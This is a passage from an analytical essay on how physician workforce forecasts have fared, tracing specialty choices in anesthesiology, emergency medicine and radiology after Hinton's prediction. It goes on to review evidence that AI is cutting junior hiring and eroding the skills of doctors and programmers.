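The most likely explanation is that people used more care than GMENAC thought they needed. The Council reported in 2005 that use of physician services per person had been rising for 20 years among Americans over 45. Green and colleagues found that the share of adults who saw a specialist in a given year rose from 23.8 percent in 1997 to 26.1 percent in 2002. Some of this additional care may have done patients little good, and physicians with time to fill may have encouraged some of it. Weiner returned to the question in 2004 and found that prepaid group practices had about 25 percent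 fewer primary care physicians and 32 percent fewer specialists than the national average.

Leaving out nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) and physician assistants pushed the error in the opposite direction. Both can do some of a physician's work, so a forecast that omits them overstates how many physicians are needed. The Council left them out in 1994, and in 2005 it again listed their growth as a factor outside its projections. By 2004, about 114,000 of them worked in primary care, alongside 222,000 primary care physicians. This may be one reason the predicted shortage of generalists was hard to find. Green and colleagues judged the supply of family physicians reasonable that year.

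### Canada's cut and its reversal

American medical schools mostly ignored the advice to shrink, but Canadian governments acted on similar advice. In 1991 the health economists Morris Barer and Greg Stoddart reported to Canada's health ministries that the number of physicians was growing faster than the population. Among other reforms, they recommended cutting medical school intake by about 10 percent. The ministers agreed to the cut in 1992, for classes starting in 1993, but left many of the other reforms undone.

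First-year intake fell from about 1,750 at the start of the 1990s to 1,577 in 1997–98. By then, complaints of a shortage were common. A 1998 forecast predicted that physicians per head would fall by 31 percent over the next 25 years. Governments then raised intake, which passed 2,500 by the end of the 2000s, about 60 percent above its low point.

The smaller classes cannot have caused the shortage that people complained of in 1998, because students who entered in 1993 graduated in about 1997 and finished even the shortest residencies in 1999. A more immediate cause was a 1993 change to the licensing rules, which made new general practitioners train for two years after medical school instead of one. The cut in intake reduced the supply of new physicians later, when governments were already trying to increase it.

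The 1998 forecast was also sensitive to small changes in its assumptions. Roberfroid and colleagues note that its predicted fall becomes a rise if each person's need for care drops by 1 percent a year and physicians become 1 percent more productive a year. Changes that small are hard to detect in a few years of data.

A limit on students can also fail because more physicians arrive from abroad than planners expected, as happened in Belgium. Its planners restricted the number of medical trainees and assumed that 100 foreign physicians would arrive each year. But the country issued 138 visas to foreign physicians in 2005 and 430 in 2007, partly because hospitals were short of trainees. As in the United States between 1988 and 1993, physicians from abroad filled the places that the planners had tried to remove.

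### Why it is hard to say who was right

A forecast can lead people to act in ways that make it false. The 1959 prediction of a physician shortage in 1975 helped bring about the expansion that prevented the shortage. In the 1990s, reports of too many specialists encouraged graduates to choose primary care.

This excuse does not apply to GMENAC's forecast. Medical schools did not make the cuts it recommended, and there were more physicians in 2000 than it had forecast. If its estimate of how many physicians would be needed had been right, the surplus would have been even larger than it predicted.

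GMENAC's supporters could still reply that the surplus existed and nobody recognised it. Green and colleagues applied GMENAC's standards to 2004 and found that the United States had one physician for every 376 people, when one for every 523 would have been enough. By that measure the country had nearly 40 percent too many physicians, just as the Council was preparing to announce a coming shortage. GMENAC had estimated the care people ought to receive, whereas the Council was mainly estimating the care they would seek and pay for.

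Planners have no agreed measure of a physician shortage. They look at vacancies, waiting times, overtime and pay, but Roberfroid and colleagues found that none of these is unambiguous. Waiting times may be long because a clinic is badly run, and planners would also have to agree on how long a wait is too long. Pay may stay flat during a shortage because a government sets it, or rise without one because a union bargains well.

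Forecasters answer that critics mistake their projections for predictions. AAMC's *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing* distinguishes a prediction, which states what will happen, from a projection, which states what would happen under given assumptions. A projection can be useful even if it never comes true, because officials can use it to see where present policy leads and to compare alternatives. Roberfroid and colleagues similarly argue that the main value of projections is in revealing trends.

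The AAMC also compared earlier projections of physician supply for 2020 with an estimate of the actual number. Half of the projected ranges contained that estimate, and older projections tended to be further off. This record is fair, but it covers only supply, which was never the main source of error. The AAMC has a financial interest in the subject, since its member hospitals would receive much of the money for additional training.

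The defence is strongest when officials treat a projection as conditional, which they often have not done. Congress fixed the number of Medicare-funded training places in law based on surplus forecasts that assumed use of care would not change. Canada adopted a single number and set aside much of the plan that came with it.

### Adding the pace of AI

A forecast for 2036 has to account for everything the older forecasts did, and also for how much of a physician's work AI will do by then. The supply of physicians should remain fairly predictable, unless AI changes when they retire or whether students apply to medical school. Each method of estimating how many physicians will be required has a different difficulty.

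A demand-based forecast uses recent records of how many patients a physician can treat, so by default it assumes that AI won't change that number. A trend forecast relies on a link between national income and the number of physicians that formed when almost all care took a physician's time. A needs-based forecast can include AI directly, but only if experts guess its effects, and GMENAC's experts disagreed widely even about conditions they treated every day.

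For the condition that needed 3,600 physicians, such guesses could change the answer considerably. If AI lets each physician handle 6,000 visits a year instead of 4,000, the country needs only 2,400. If care also becomes easier to get and patients make 4.5 visits a year instead of three, the number returns to 3,600. If physicians must then spend one day in five checking the AI's work, it rises to 4,500. The older models don't include time spent checking AI, because they count physicians by the patients they treat.

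The Council left nurse practitioners out of its calculations twice in eleven years, even though planners could count them and knew their training and the legal limits on what they could do. AI systems will probably be harder to account for, because they change much faster and the number in use is a poor measure of how much work they replace.

A planner could publish a range wide enough to cover all these possibilities, but it would probably run from a large surplus to a large shortage, as the Council's range did in 2005. The Council therefore recommended a modest expansion, with further study before anything larger. It noted that the country could recruit fewer physicians from abroad if the shortage was smaller than expected. Rolling plans, which officials revise every few years, apply the same idea. They might have prevented a forecast from the 1990s from limiting residency places until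 2020, though they would not have made that decade's forecasts more accurate.

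## What happened when a specialty was told it would shrink?

Workforce forecasts also reach medical students who are choosing a specialty. In their last year, American students and residency programs rank one another, and a national system called the Match assigns the places each March. Its records show how many people wanted a specialty before and after a forecast that demand would fall. Far fewer students sought places in anesthesiology in the mid-1990s and in emergency medicine in 2022. In radiology, applications rose after the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists.

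### Anesthesiology in the 1990s

In 1991 a record 950 graduates of American medical schools chose anesthesiology, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *The Time for Future Doctors to Enter Anesthesiology Is Now* (1998). By the time they finished training in 1995, many people expected managed care to reduce demand for specialists, and some health economists suggested that nurses could do the anesthesiologist's job.

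The American Society of Anesthesiologists hired the consultants Abt Associates in 1993 to estimate how many anesthesiologists the country would need. Alan Grogono, a retired department head, described the result in the *ASA Newsletter* (2004). Abt's most optimistic projections implied that programs were training about 30 percent too many residents, and its most pessimistic implied that they should train nobody for the next 16 years.

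Anesthesiology was already one of the two specialties whose graduates had the most trouble finding acceptable posts in 1994, according to the survey *Initial Employment Status of Resident Physicians Completing Training in 1995*, although they had less trouble a year later. Grogono thought employers had made the problem worse by delaying hiring because they expected recruits to become cheaper.

Stark reports in *Doctor Dilemma* that the number of American students entering anesthesiology through two matching programs fell from 831 in 1993 to 169 in 1996. The University of Pennsylvania's residency, which had taken as many as 33 people, took seven in 1997. David Longnecker, who chaired the department, called the national drop "a remarkable overreaction". More than a fifth of the residents who began anesthesia training in 1994 left before their third year.

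The matching figures overstate the loss because other American graduates entered by different routes. Grogono counted everyone who started anesthesia training and found that the number of American graduates fell 69 percent, from 1,609 in 1992 to 493 in 1997. Doctors trained abroad took many of the empty places. By 2000 they made up more than half of newly qualified anesthesiologists, according to Pelletier‐Bui, Hopson and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the code on the emergency medicine match*.

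Programs therefore trained an average of 1,360 anesthesiologists a year in the decade to 2004, more than in any of Abt's scenarios. This would have produced a surplus if Abt had been right about demand, but Abt had underestimated how many anesthesiologists hospitals would want, and the country had what Grogono called a significant shortage. The students who stayed away cannot have prevented a surplus, because supply exceeded Abt's highest figure without them.

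Grogono believed that recruitment would have dropped even without the Abt report, since interest was already falling before it appeared, but that the report deepened the anxiety and kept students away for years. Radiology supports his first point, because Abt's study did not cover radiologists and the number of American students matching in radiology still fell from 699 to 440 between 1993 and 1997.

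Applications to anesthesiology did not begin to recover until 2001, when new data indicated a serious shortage. Ten years later the number entering the specialty was still below its 1993 level. The specialty is now popular again, and Becker's ASC (2026) reports that nearly every place filled in the 2026 Match. *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, lists federal projections that the supply of anesthesiologists will be 83 percent of demand that year.

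### Emergency medicine after 2021

In August 2021 a task force led by the American College of Emergency Physicians projected that the United States would have 7,845 more emergency physicians than it needed by 2030. Marco, Courtney and colleagues (2021) assumed in *The Emergency Medicine Physician Workforce* that supply and demand were equal at the start. In their most likely scenario, the number of trainees grew by 2 percent a year, 3 percent of emergency physicians left each year, and visits to emergency departments rose 11 percent above their 2018 level. They also assumed in this scenario that nurse practitioners and physician assistants would see a fifth of the patients.

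For more than a decade, the specialty had left fewer than 30 places a year unfilled. The Match figures below for 2026 come from Credentialing Resource Center's *Key takeaways from Match Day 2026* (2026), and the rest come from *Five-Year Trends in Emergency Medicine Match Results and Future Outlook* by Sheng, Simon and colleagues (2025).

| Match | Places offered | Applicants | Places unfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
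| 2020 | 2,665 | 3,323 | 13 |
| 2021 | 2,840 | 3,734 | 14 |
| 2022 | 2,921 | 3,081 | 219 |
| 2023 | 3,010 | 2,765 | 554 |
| 2024 | 3,026 | 3,574 | 135 |
| 2025 | 3,068 | 3,753 | 65 |
| 2026 | 3,198 | Not given | 140 |

The loss of applicants accounts for about two-thirds of the new vacancies in emergency medicine between 2021 and 2023, when programs added 170 places and 370 fewer people matched. Some emergency physicians blamed the growth in training places. One of them, Dr. Schmitz, argues in the Texas Medical Association's *Stable or Critical?* that this growth mattered more than any loss of interest among students. The 2,765 people who applied in 2023 would have been more than enough to fill the 1,786 places offered in 2014, but programs expanded gradually, while the number of applicants fell by 26 percent in two years.

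The timing suggests that the projection deterred students, though the pandemic makes it hard to say by how much. Emergency departments were overcrowded, their staff were exhausted, and many physicians disliked working for the companies that had taken over their practices. Any of these could also have led students to choose another specialty.

A supplementary round after the main Match filled all but 44 of the places left open in 2023, according to Pelletier‐Bui and colleagues. By 2025 the specialty had more applicants than ever, but the mix of schools they came from had changed. Seniors at American schools that grant the MD degree took 1,765 places in 2021 and 1,377 in 2025. Graduates of osteopathic schools, which grant a different medical degree, and of foreign schools made up the difference.

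Meanwhile the projection began to look doubtful. Gettel, Courtney and Venkatesh (2022), in *Emergency Medicine Workforce Entry & Attrition*, pointed out that if 4 percent of emergency physicians left each year instead of 3 percent, the surplus would shrink from 7,845 to 2,486. Medicare records for 2013 to 2019 showed that 5.3 to 5.7 percent had left in a typical year. Some came back, and HealthLeaders puts the permanent departure rate at 3.8 to 4.9 percent. If each further point of attrition reduces the surplus by the same amount, that range implies anything from a surplus of about 3,600 to a shortage of about 2,300.

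Chaudhary and Agrawal (2026), in *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability*, also conclude that the task force exaggerated the surplus. They argue partly that the pandemic made demand look too low by emptying emergency departments in 2020. This is unconvincing, because the task force measured growth in visits from 2018. Their argument that patients have become sicker is stronger. The share of visits needing critical care rose from 7.9 percent in 2019 to 11 percent in 2022, and these patients take more of a physician's time.

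In November 2024 the Health Resources and Services Administration still projected a surplus, with 16 percent more emergency physicians in 2037 than the country would need. Students had already started returning to the specialty before that projection, and the number of applicants rose again in spring 2025. Most applicants must have discounted the forecast or decided that they could find work anyway.

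### Hinton's prediction and radiology applications

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks on which modern AI depends, said at a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff without looking down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). In 2025 Hinton clarified that his prediction had concerned only image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI and become more efficient.

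Radiology's worst years for recruitment came before this. The number of applicants from American medical schools peaked in 2009 and then fell every year to 2013, according to *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?*. Shi (2015) reports in *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* that the specialty had its fewest applicants in 15 years in 2015, and that 55 of 166 programs had vacancies.

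Interest in radiology was already recovering when Hinton spoke, and it kept recovering afterward. *Trends in radiology applications over time*, a student forum's copy of official figures, shows that 808 seniors from MD-granting schools applied in 2016, 916 in 2017 and 1,005 in 2018. The average program received 445 applications for the 2016 Match and 619 for 2021, partly because applicants each applied to more programs.

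| Match | Applicants | Places | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,141 | 999 | 1.1 |
| 2018 | 1,603 | 944 | 1.7 |
| 2019 | 1,520 | 965 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,176 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 1,914 | 1,186 | 1.6 |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,210 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,241 | 1.4 |

These figures cover diagnostic radiology and come from several sources, so small differences between years mean little. The numbers for 2018 and 2019, from the forum thread *2019 Match Data* (2019), leave out the minority of places that students enter straight from medical school. For 2023, RT Medical's *U.S. Radiology Training Programs Offer More Positions Than Ever* (2026) gives 2,014 applicants, while the figures in Radiology Business (2024) imply 2,048.

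Radiology programs filled nearly all their training places. In the small group of programs that take students straight from medical school, the share with no vacancies rose from 88.3 percent in 2014 to 100 percent in 2018, according to AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018). Diagnostic radiology filled every place in 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology fills all available positions on resident Match Day 2023* (2023), and all but four in 2024. The fill rate in 2025 was 98.4 percent, counting interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide procedures. In 2026, programs in the two fields offered a record 1,478 places, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), and filled all but 35 of them, or 97.6 percent.

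The number of applicants has nevertheless fallen by 14 percent since 2023. Most of the fall happened by 2025, when Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reported 1,759 applicants. Francis Deng, a radiologist who follows the Match, thinks that uncertainty about AI may be one reason, along with the specialty's finances, but notes that interest in radiology has always fluctuated. If AI is responsible, students are probably responding to the systems released since late 2022, not to a remark made when they were in school. Match records cannot show whether AI is responsible, because they do not record why anyone chose another specialty.

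Students may have ignored Hinton because radiologists could still find work. Anesthesiology students in 1995 could see older colleagues struggling to find jobs, and they reacted at once, as the cobweb model predicts. A forecast about AI may therefore have little effect on students until new graduates have trouble finding work.

### Did the prediction cause the shortage?

The United States is short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. According to a popular account, Hinton helped create this shortage by frightening students away.

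The dates rule out most of that account. Students in the 2017 Match, the first after Hinton spoke, did not finish residency until 2022, and those who took a one-year fellowship started work in 2023. The number of applicants had also risen. A drop in applicants would have reduced the number of radiologists only if it had left training places empty, and hardly any were. The 35 places left vacant in 2026 equal about 0.1 percent of the country's radiologists, and anyone who filled them would not have qualified until 2031.

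Hinton could also have discouraged hospitals from adding places. The number of diagnostic places fell from 1,168 in 2016 to 1,090 in 2017, but this was probably because interventional radiology had just started to recruit its own residents. Between 2002 and 2025, radiology residency places increased by 66 percent, while places in all specialties increased by 89 percent, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026). That comparison starts 14 years before Hinton's prediction, so it is weak evidence that he slowed radiology's growth.

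Rising demand is a better explanation. Radiology caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans are getting older, more have health insurance, and AI tools have made scans cheaper and faster to produce. Radiologists are also leaving the profession more often. The American College of Radiology (ACR) puts annual attrition at 1.1 percent in 2014, 2 percent in 2019 and 2.5 percent in 2022, so most of the rise came before the pandemic.

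A lack of training places is also part of the explanation. For most of the past decade there have been at least 1.5 applicants for each radiology place, so more places would have produced more radiologists. But the number of places has risen considerably, even though Congress capped the number that Medicare would fund, and radiologists often describe this differently. *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, from the Radiological Society of North America, states that the number of training positions has been relatively flat for 30 years.

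Some accounts also confuse radiologists with radiologic technologists. Jones illustrates Hinton's mistake with the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. But technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's prediction was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images.

### More places, but few more radiologists

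News reports have contrasted a 33 percent rise in radiology residency places with a 12 percent rise in practising radiologists. Both figures come from a study led by Ajay Malhotra of Yale, but they cover different periods. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the number of places rose from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025, while the number of practising radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022. The number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5.

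The training lag explains part of the gap. A radiologist who completed a one-year fellowship in 2022 had matched in 2016, so the 2022 count includes no one from the larger classes that followed. Residents who matched in 2025 will not finish their fellowships until 2031.

The two percentages also measure different things, since one concerns the number of people entering training each year and the other concerns the total number of practising radiologists. The 359 radiology places added between 2010 and 2025 bring in extra people equal to only about 1 percent of practising radiologists each year. Larger classes would take many years to raise the total by a third, even if radiologists left no sooner than before.

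Many did leave sooner. About 960 of the country's 38,306 radiologists left in 2022, compared with about 420 if attrition had stayed at its 2014 rate. Those 540 extra departures in one year outnumber all the places added over 15 years.

A study by the ACR's research institute found that the number of radiologists grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, considerably faster than in Malhotra's data. The institute's projections suggest that the shortage will neither improve nor get much worse. If attrition stays at its level since the pandemic and the number of residency places does not change, the institute expects 20.9 percent more radiologists in 2055. Over the same period, it expects the use of MRI to grow by 17 percent and of CT by 25 percent.

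### Imaging AI in 2026 and the physician's signature

Hinton's ten years ended in 2026 with radiologists in greater demand than before. This shows that the advice to stop training them was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's current or future abilities.

Hinton was closer to right about AI reading images than the job market suggests. The AI drafts at Northwestern Medicine cut the time per X-ray by 15 percent without reducing accuracy, although the system missed some urgent cases. That system was in use in early 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since, so imaging AI in late 2026 can probably do at least as well.

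A time saving of that size would not have put anyone out of work. With 25 percent more scans to read and 15 percent less time spent on each, radiologists would still spend about 6 percent more time reading than before. Their total reading time would fall only if AI saved more than 20 percent per scan. RT Medical reported in 2026 that AI had not yet made the specialty substantially more productive.

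Reading scans is also only part of the job. Radiologists advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, argues that when AI speeds up one task, doctors spend more time on the others, and that the job will survive until AI can do all of them. If so, we would expect the ten years of full employment since 2016 whether complete automation is near or never happens, so we can't use that record to tell which is the case.

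Payment rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as does Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A hospital that let AI report scans alone would lose that income, however accurate the AI was. It is also unclear who would be liable if the AI missed a diagnosis. While the payment rule lasts, the number of working radiologists is a poor guide to how many are needed alongside AI. The government could change the rule in far less time than it takes to train a radiologist, and demand could then fall much faster than it has risen.

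Acting on Hinton's advice would still have left the country with far fewer radiologists. If programs had taken nobody from the 2017 Match onwards, it would have lost the five classes that finished residency between 2022 and 2026. Those classes contain roughly 5,600 people, equal to about one-seventh of the number of radiologists practising in 2022. If programs had noticed the mistake in 2026 and restarted with the 2027 Match, the first new radiologists would have finished residency in 2032. By then the country would have lost ten classes, or more than 11,000 radiologists.

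## Is AI already thinning the supply of future experts?

Radiology still had trainees after 2016 because hospitals kept offering residency places and students kept filling them. Many other professions have no residency system. Young lawyers and programmers learn much of the work in their first jobs, so the number of future experts depends on how many beginners employers hire and what work those beginners are given. AI could reduce that number if employers hire fewer juniors, or if the juniors they hire learn less because AI does the work that juniors used to learn from.

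Since late 2022, employment among young Americans has weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Researchers have also found that some experienced doctors, and some programmers learning something new, do worse without AI after using it. A shortage of senior experts might follow, but that is still a prediction.

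### Hiring in the United States

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks and divided them into five groups.

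Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three groups. If employment in the exposed occupations had grown as fast, it would have reached 110 percent of its 2022 level instead of 89 percent, which is 19 percent lower. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

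Experienced workers in the exposed occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. The gap for young workers was 15 percent in July 2025 by the same measure and has since widened.

Employers took on fewer young newcomers in jobs exposed to AI. The rate at which young people left or lost those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The drop in hiring is easy to overlook because employers don't announce a decision not to hire.

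The fall in young workers' employment also depends on how people use AI. The AI company Anthropic publishes data on whether users ask its model, Claude, to do a task outright or to help them with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, but found no similar fall where it mostly helped. In the occupations where it mostly helped, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster.

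*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms instead of occupations, using online résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if the firm had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up 3.7 percent of the firms but employed about 16 percent of the workers.

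From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment continued on its earlier path. Most of the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring, and adopters promoted slightly more of their juniors.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when firms had barely started to use the technology. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those employers were too optimistic about AI, hiring could recover. Other firms may have hired some of the people whom adopters turned away, so a relative fall of 9 percent does not mean that the country lost 9 percent of its junior jobs.

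### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern in hiring but no clear loss of jobs. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC reported in Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring of young people at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

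In *Generative AI*, their summary of the study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that fewer contracts are ending as well. Total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms.

A firm can hire fewer junior staff and still employ the same number if fewer leave. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff and used to hire and lose 25 a year. If it now hires and loses 18, it still has 100, although hiring has fallen by 28 percent. Over ten years, however, it hires 180 people instead of 250. Each of them stays longer and may learn more, so the number of future experts could fall by less than hiring did.

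CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for weaker youth hiring. Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market for beginners was weak in general. AI could still have had an additional effect in some occupations. In France, youth hiring also fell in general, but it fell much more in jobs exposed to AI.

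Employers' explanations are of limited help. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, notes that some firms blame AI for redundancies that have other causes.

### Telling AI apart from other causes

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Either could have reduced junior hiring at about the same time as AI, so the timing alone is weak evidence that AI was the cause. But these explanations predict different patterns in hiring.

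| Explanation | What it predicts | What the American data show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | The gap shrinks after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, and stops growing once rates fall | Allowing for rates makes almost no difference, and the gap kept widening after rates fell |
| Over-hiring in the pandemic | Exposed jobs return to their earlier position and stay there | They were back by November 2022, then fell about 17 points further |
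| Remote work, which makes beginners harder to train | The gap appears only in jobs that people can do from home | It also appears in other jobs, though studies disagree about how much remote work explains |
| Trouble affecting graduates in general | The gap shrinks when occupations with similar shares of graduates are compared | It halves |
| AI | Beginners lose most, in tasks that AI takes over and at firms that adopt it | All of this appears, but adopting firms also differ from others in size and in other ways |

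Education is the hardest of these to separate from AI. Before adjustment, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

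The smaller figures would be right if something other than AI had hurt graduates, such as poor teaching during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range and describe their results as early indicators rather than proof of cause.

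The ADP sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI grew by 13.2 points in that sample, but by only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey. The shorter summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that most of this discrepancy lies in education, health care and public administration. ADP data may therefore poorly reflect hiring in hospitals and government, which employ many of the experts who will oversee AI.

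Hosseini and Lichtinger separately tested whether interest rates could explain their result. They looked at how junior employment had responded to past surprises in monetary policy, and found no sign that it was more sensitive at firms that later adopted AI. Interest rates are therefore an unlikely explanation, but adopters may already have been planning to employ fewer juniors for some other reason.

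Better evidence would come from a large employer that introduced AI at its offices in random order and recorded how many juniors each office hired. Continued monitoring will also help, because if the gap persists through the next strong job market, interest rates and over-hiring will be very hard to defend as explanations.

### Which future experts the figures cover

Few doctors or lawyers are in the 22-to-25 age group. An American who goes straight through college and medical school starts residency at about 26, and most new lawyers are at least 25. For workers aged 26 to 30, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths is 5 points in one version of the ADP sample and 7 in another, and only the 7-point gap is clearly different from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also class lawyers' exposure as relatively low, because so much of their work involves dealing with people.

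The figures fit programming much better. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has started to fall over the past two years in both France and the United States, although the industry's output is still growing. It finds that the fall is concentrated among young entrants in both countries. Someone will have to check the code that AI writes, so if a shortage of experienced overseers appears, it may appear first in programming.

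Hospitals and governments fix the number of trainee doctors, so the greater risk in medicine is that new doctors finish training less skilled than earlier ones did, or that practising doctors lose skills.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen. They were taking part in a trial in which doctors used the AI for some patients and not for others, depending on the date.

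Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies before and 22.4 percent after. That is 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000, with a margin of error from 16 to 105.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused when they search without them.

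The study was observational, however, and as Gan and Gan point out, it cannot separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the patients. The patients in the two periods were different people. Doctors also find fewer adenomas when they are tired or hurried, and the centres were busier in the second period. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in that period, including those done with AI, which was 74 percent more than in the first.

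Another reason for caution is that doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of the examinations done with AI, also below the 28.4 percent before AI arrived. Since such systems usually raise detection, something besides the AI may have made adenomas harder to find or less common in the second period, or the doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it. We cannot tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

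If the loss was real, it happened within three months in people with years of practice. Perceptual skills usually decay more slowly, so this looks more like a change of habit, which a few weeks of unaided work might reverse. A replication would need to follow the same doctors for longer, test them on identical recorded examinations before and after, and include a group that never used AI. It should also test whether any lost skill returns, because a temporary loss calls for regular practice, as airlines and nuclear plants already require, while a permanent one would reduce the number of people able to check the AI.

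### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the other possibility, that people who use AI never acquire the skill. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. All had to complete two short tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI.

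The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), which come closest to what an overseer does. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. The difference was small partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant mattered a great deal. Participants who had it write the code, or who kept handing it their errors to fix, generally scored below 40 percent. Three other groups scored 65 percent or more:

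- Some asked only about concepts, then wrote the code and fixed their own mistakes.
- Some asked for an explanation along with each piece of code.
- Some let the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result.

The people who asked only about concepts were also among the fastest, so learning did not have to slow them down. But participants chose their own approaches, and each group contained only a handful of people. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able from the start. Assigning some people to ask only about concepts and others to delegate everything in a trial would test whether the approach itself helps.

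The quiz also came straight after the tasks and covered a single library. It measured what people learned in about an hour, which is weak evidence of who becomes a good engineer after five years. Any advantage participants gained from struggling without AI may fade, or it may grow as later lessons build on it.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) describes a milder result that Wiles and colleagues found in 2024. People given AI during a skill-building task did much better while they had it, but without it they were no better than before. The programmers, by contrast, ended up worse than people who had learned without AI. In both experiments, anyone who judged the participants by their assisted work would have overestimated their skill.

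Juniors might make up for lost practice if employers gave them harder work sooner. Hosseini and Lichtinger looked for this in job advertisements, which are an imperfect record of what people do at work. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI could do became less common in advertisements for junior posts, but senior tasks have not measurably moved into those posts so far.

### Teaching skills without routine work

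Routine work was never an efficient way to learn. Trainees see common cases many times, see rare ones by chance, and often get no feedback. At Northwestern Medicine, a trainee would have to read around 150,000 X-rays to see 50 urgent, unexpected pneumothoraxes. An instructor with an archive could show a trainee 50 in a day, mixed with normal images, and explain each mistake immediately.

Good evidence supports this kind of practice. McGaghie and colleagues (2011) combined 14 studies comparing ordinary clinical training with simulation in which learners repeated a skill and received feedback until they mastered it. Simulation produced clearly better results for skills such as inserting a catheter into a large vein or managing a cardiac arrest.

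These are well-defined procedures whose steps an instructor can list. But much of an overseer's work is noticing problems that nobody has pointed out. People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, so a trainee who finds nearly every pneumothorax in a set full of them may still miss one on an ordinary shift. Gan and Gan conclude that trainers have to check, task by task, whether designed exercises cover the range of cases met in routine work.

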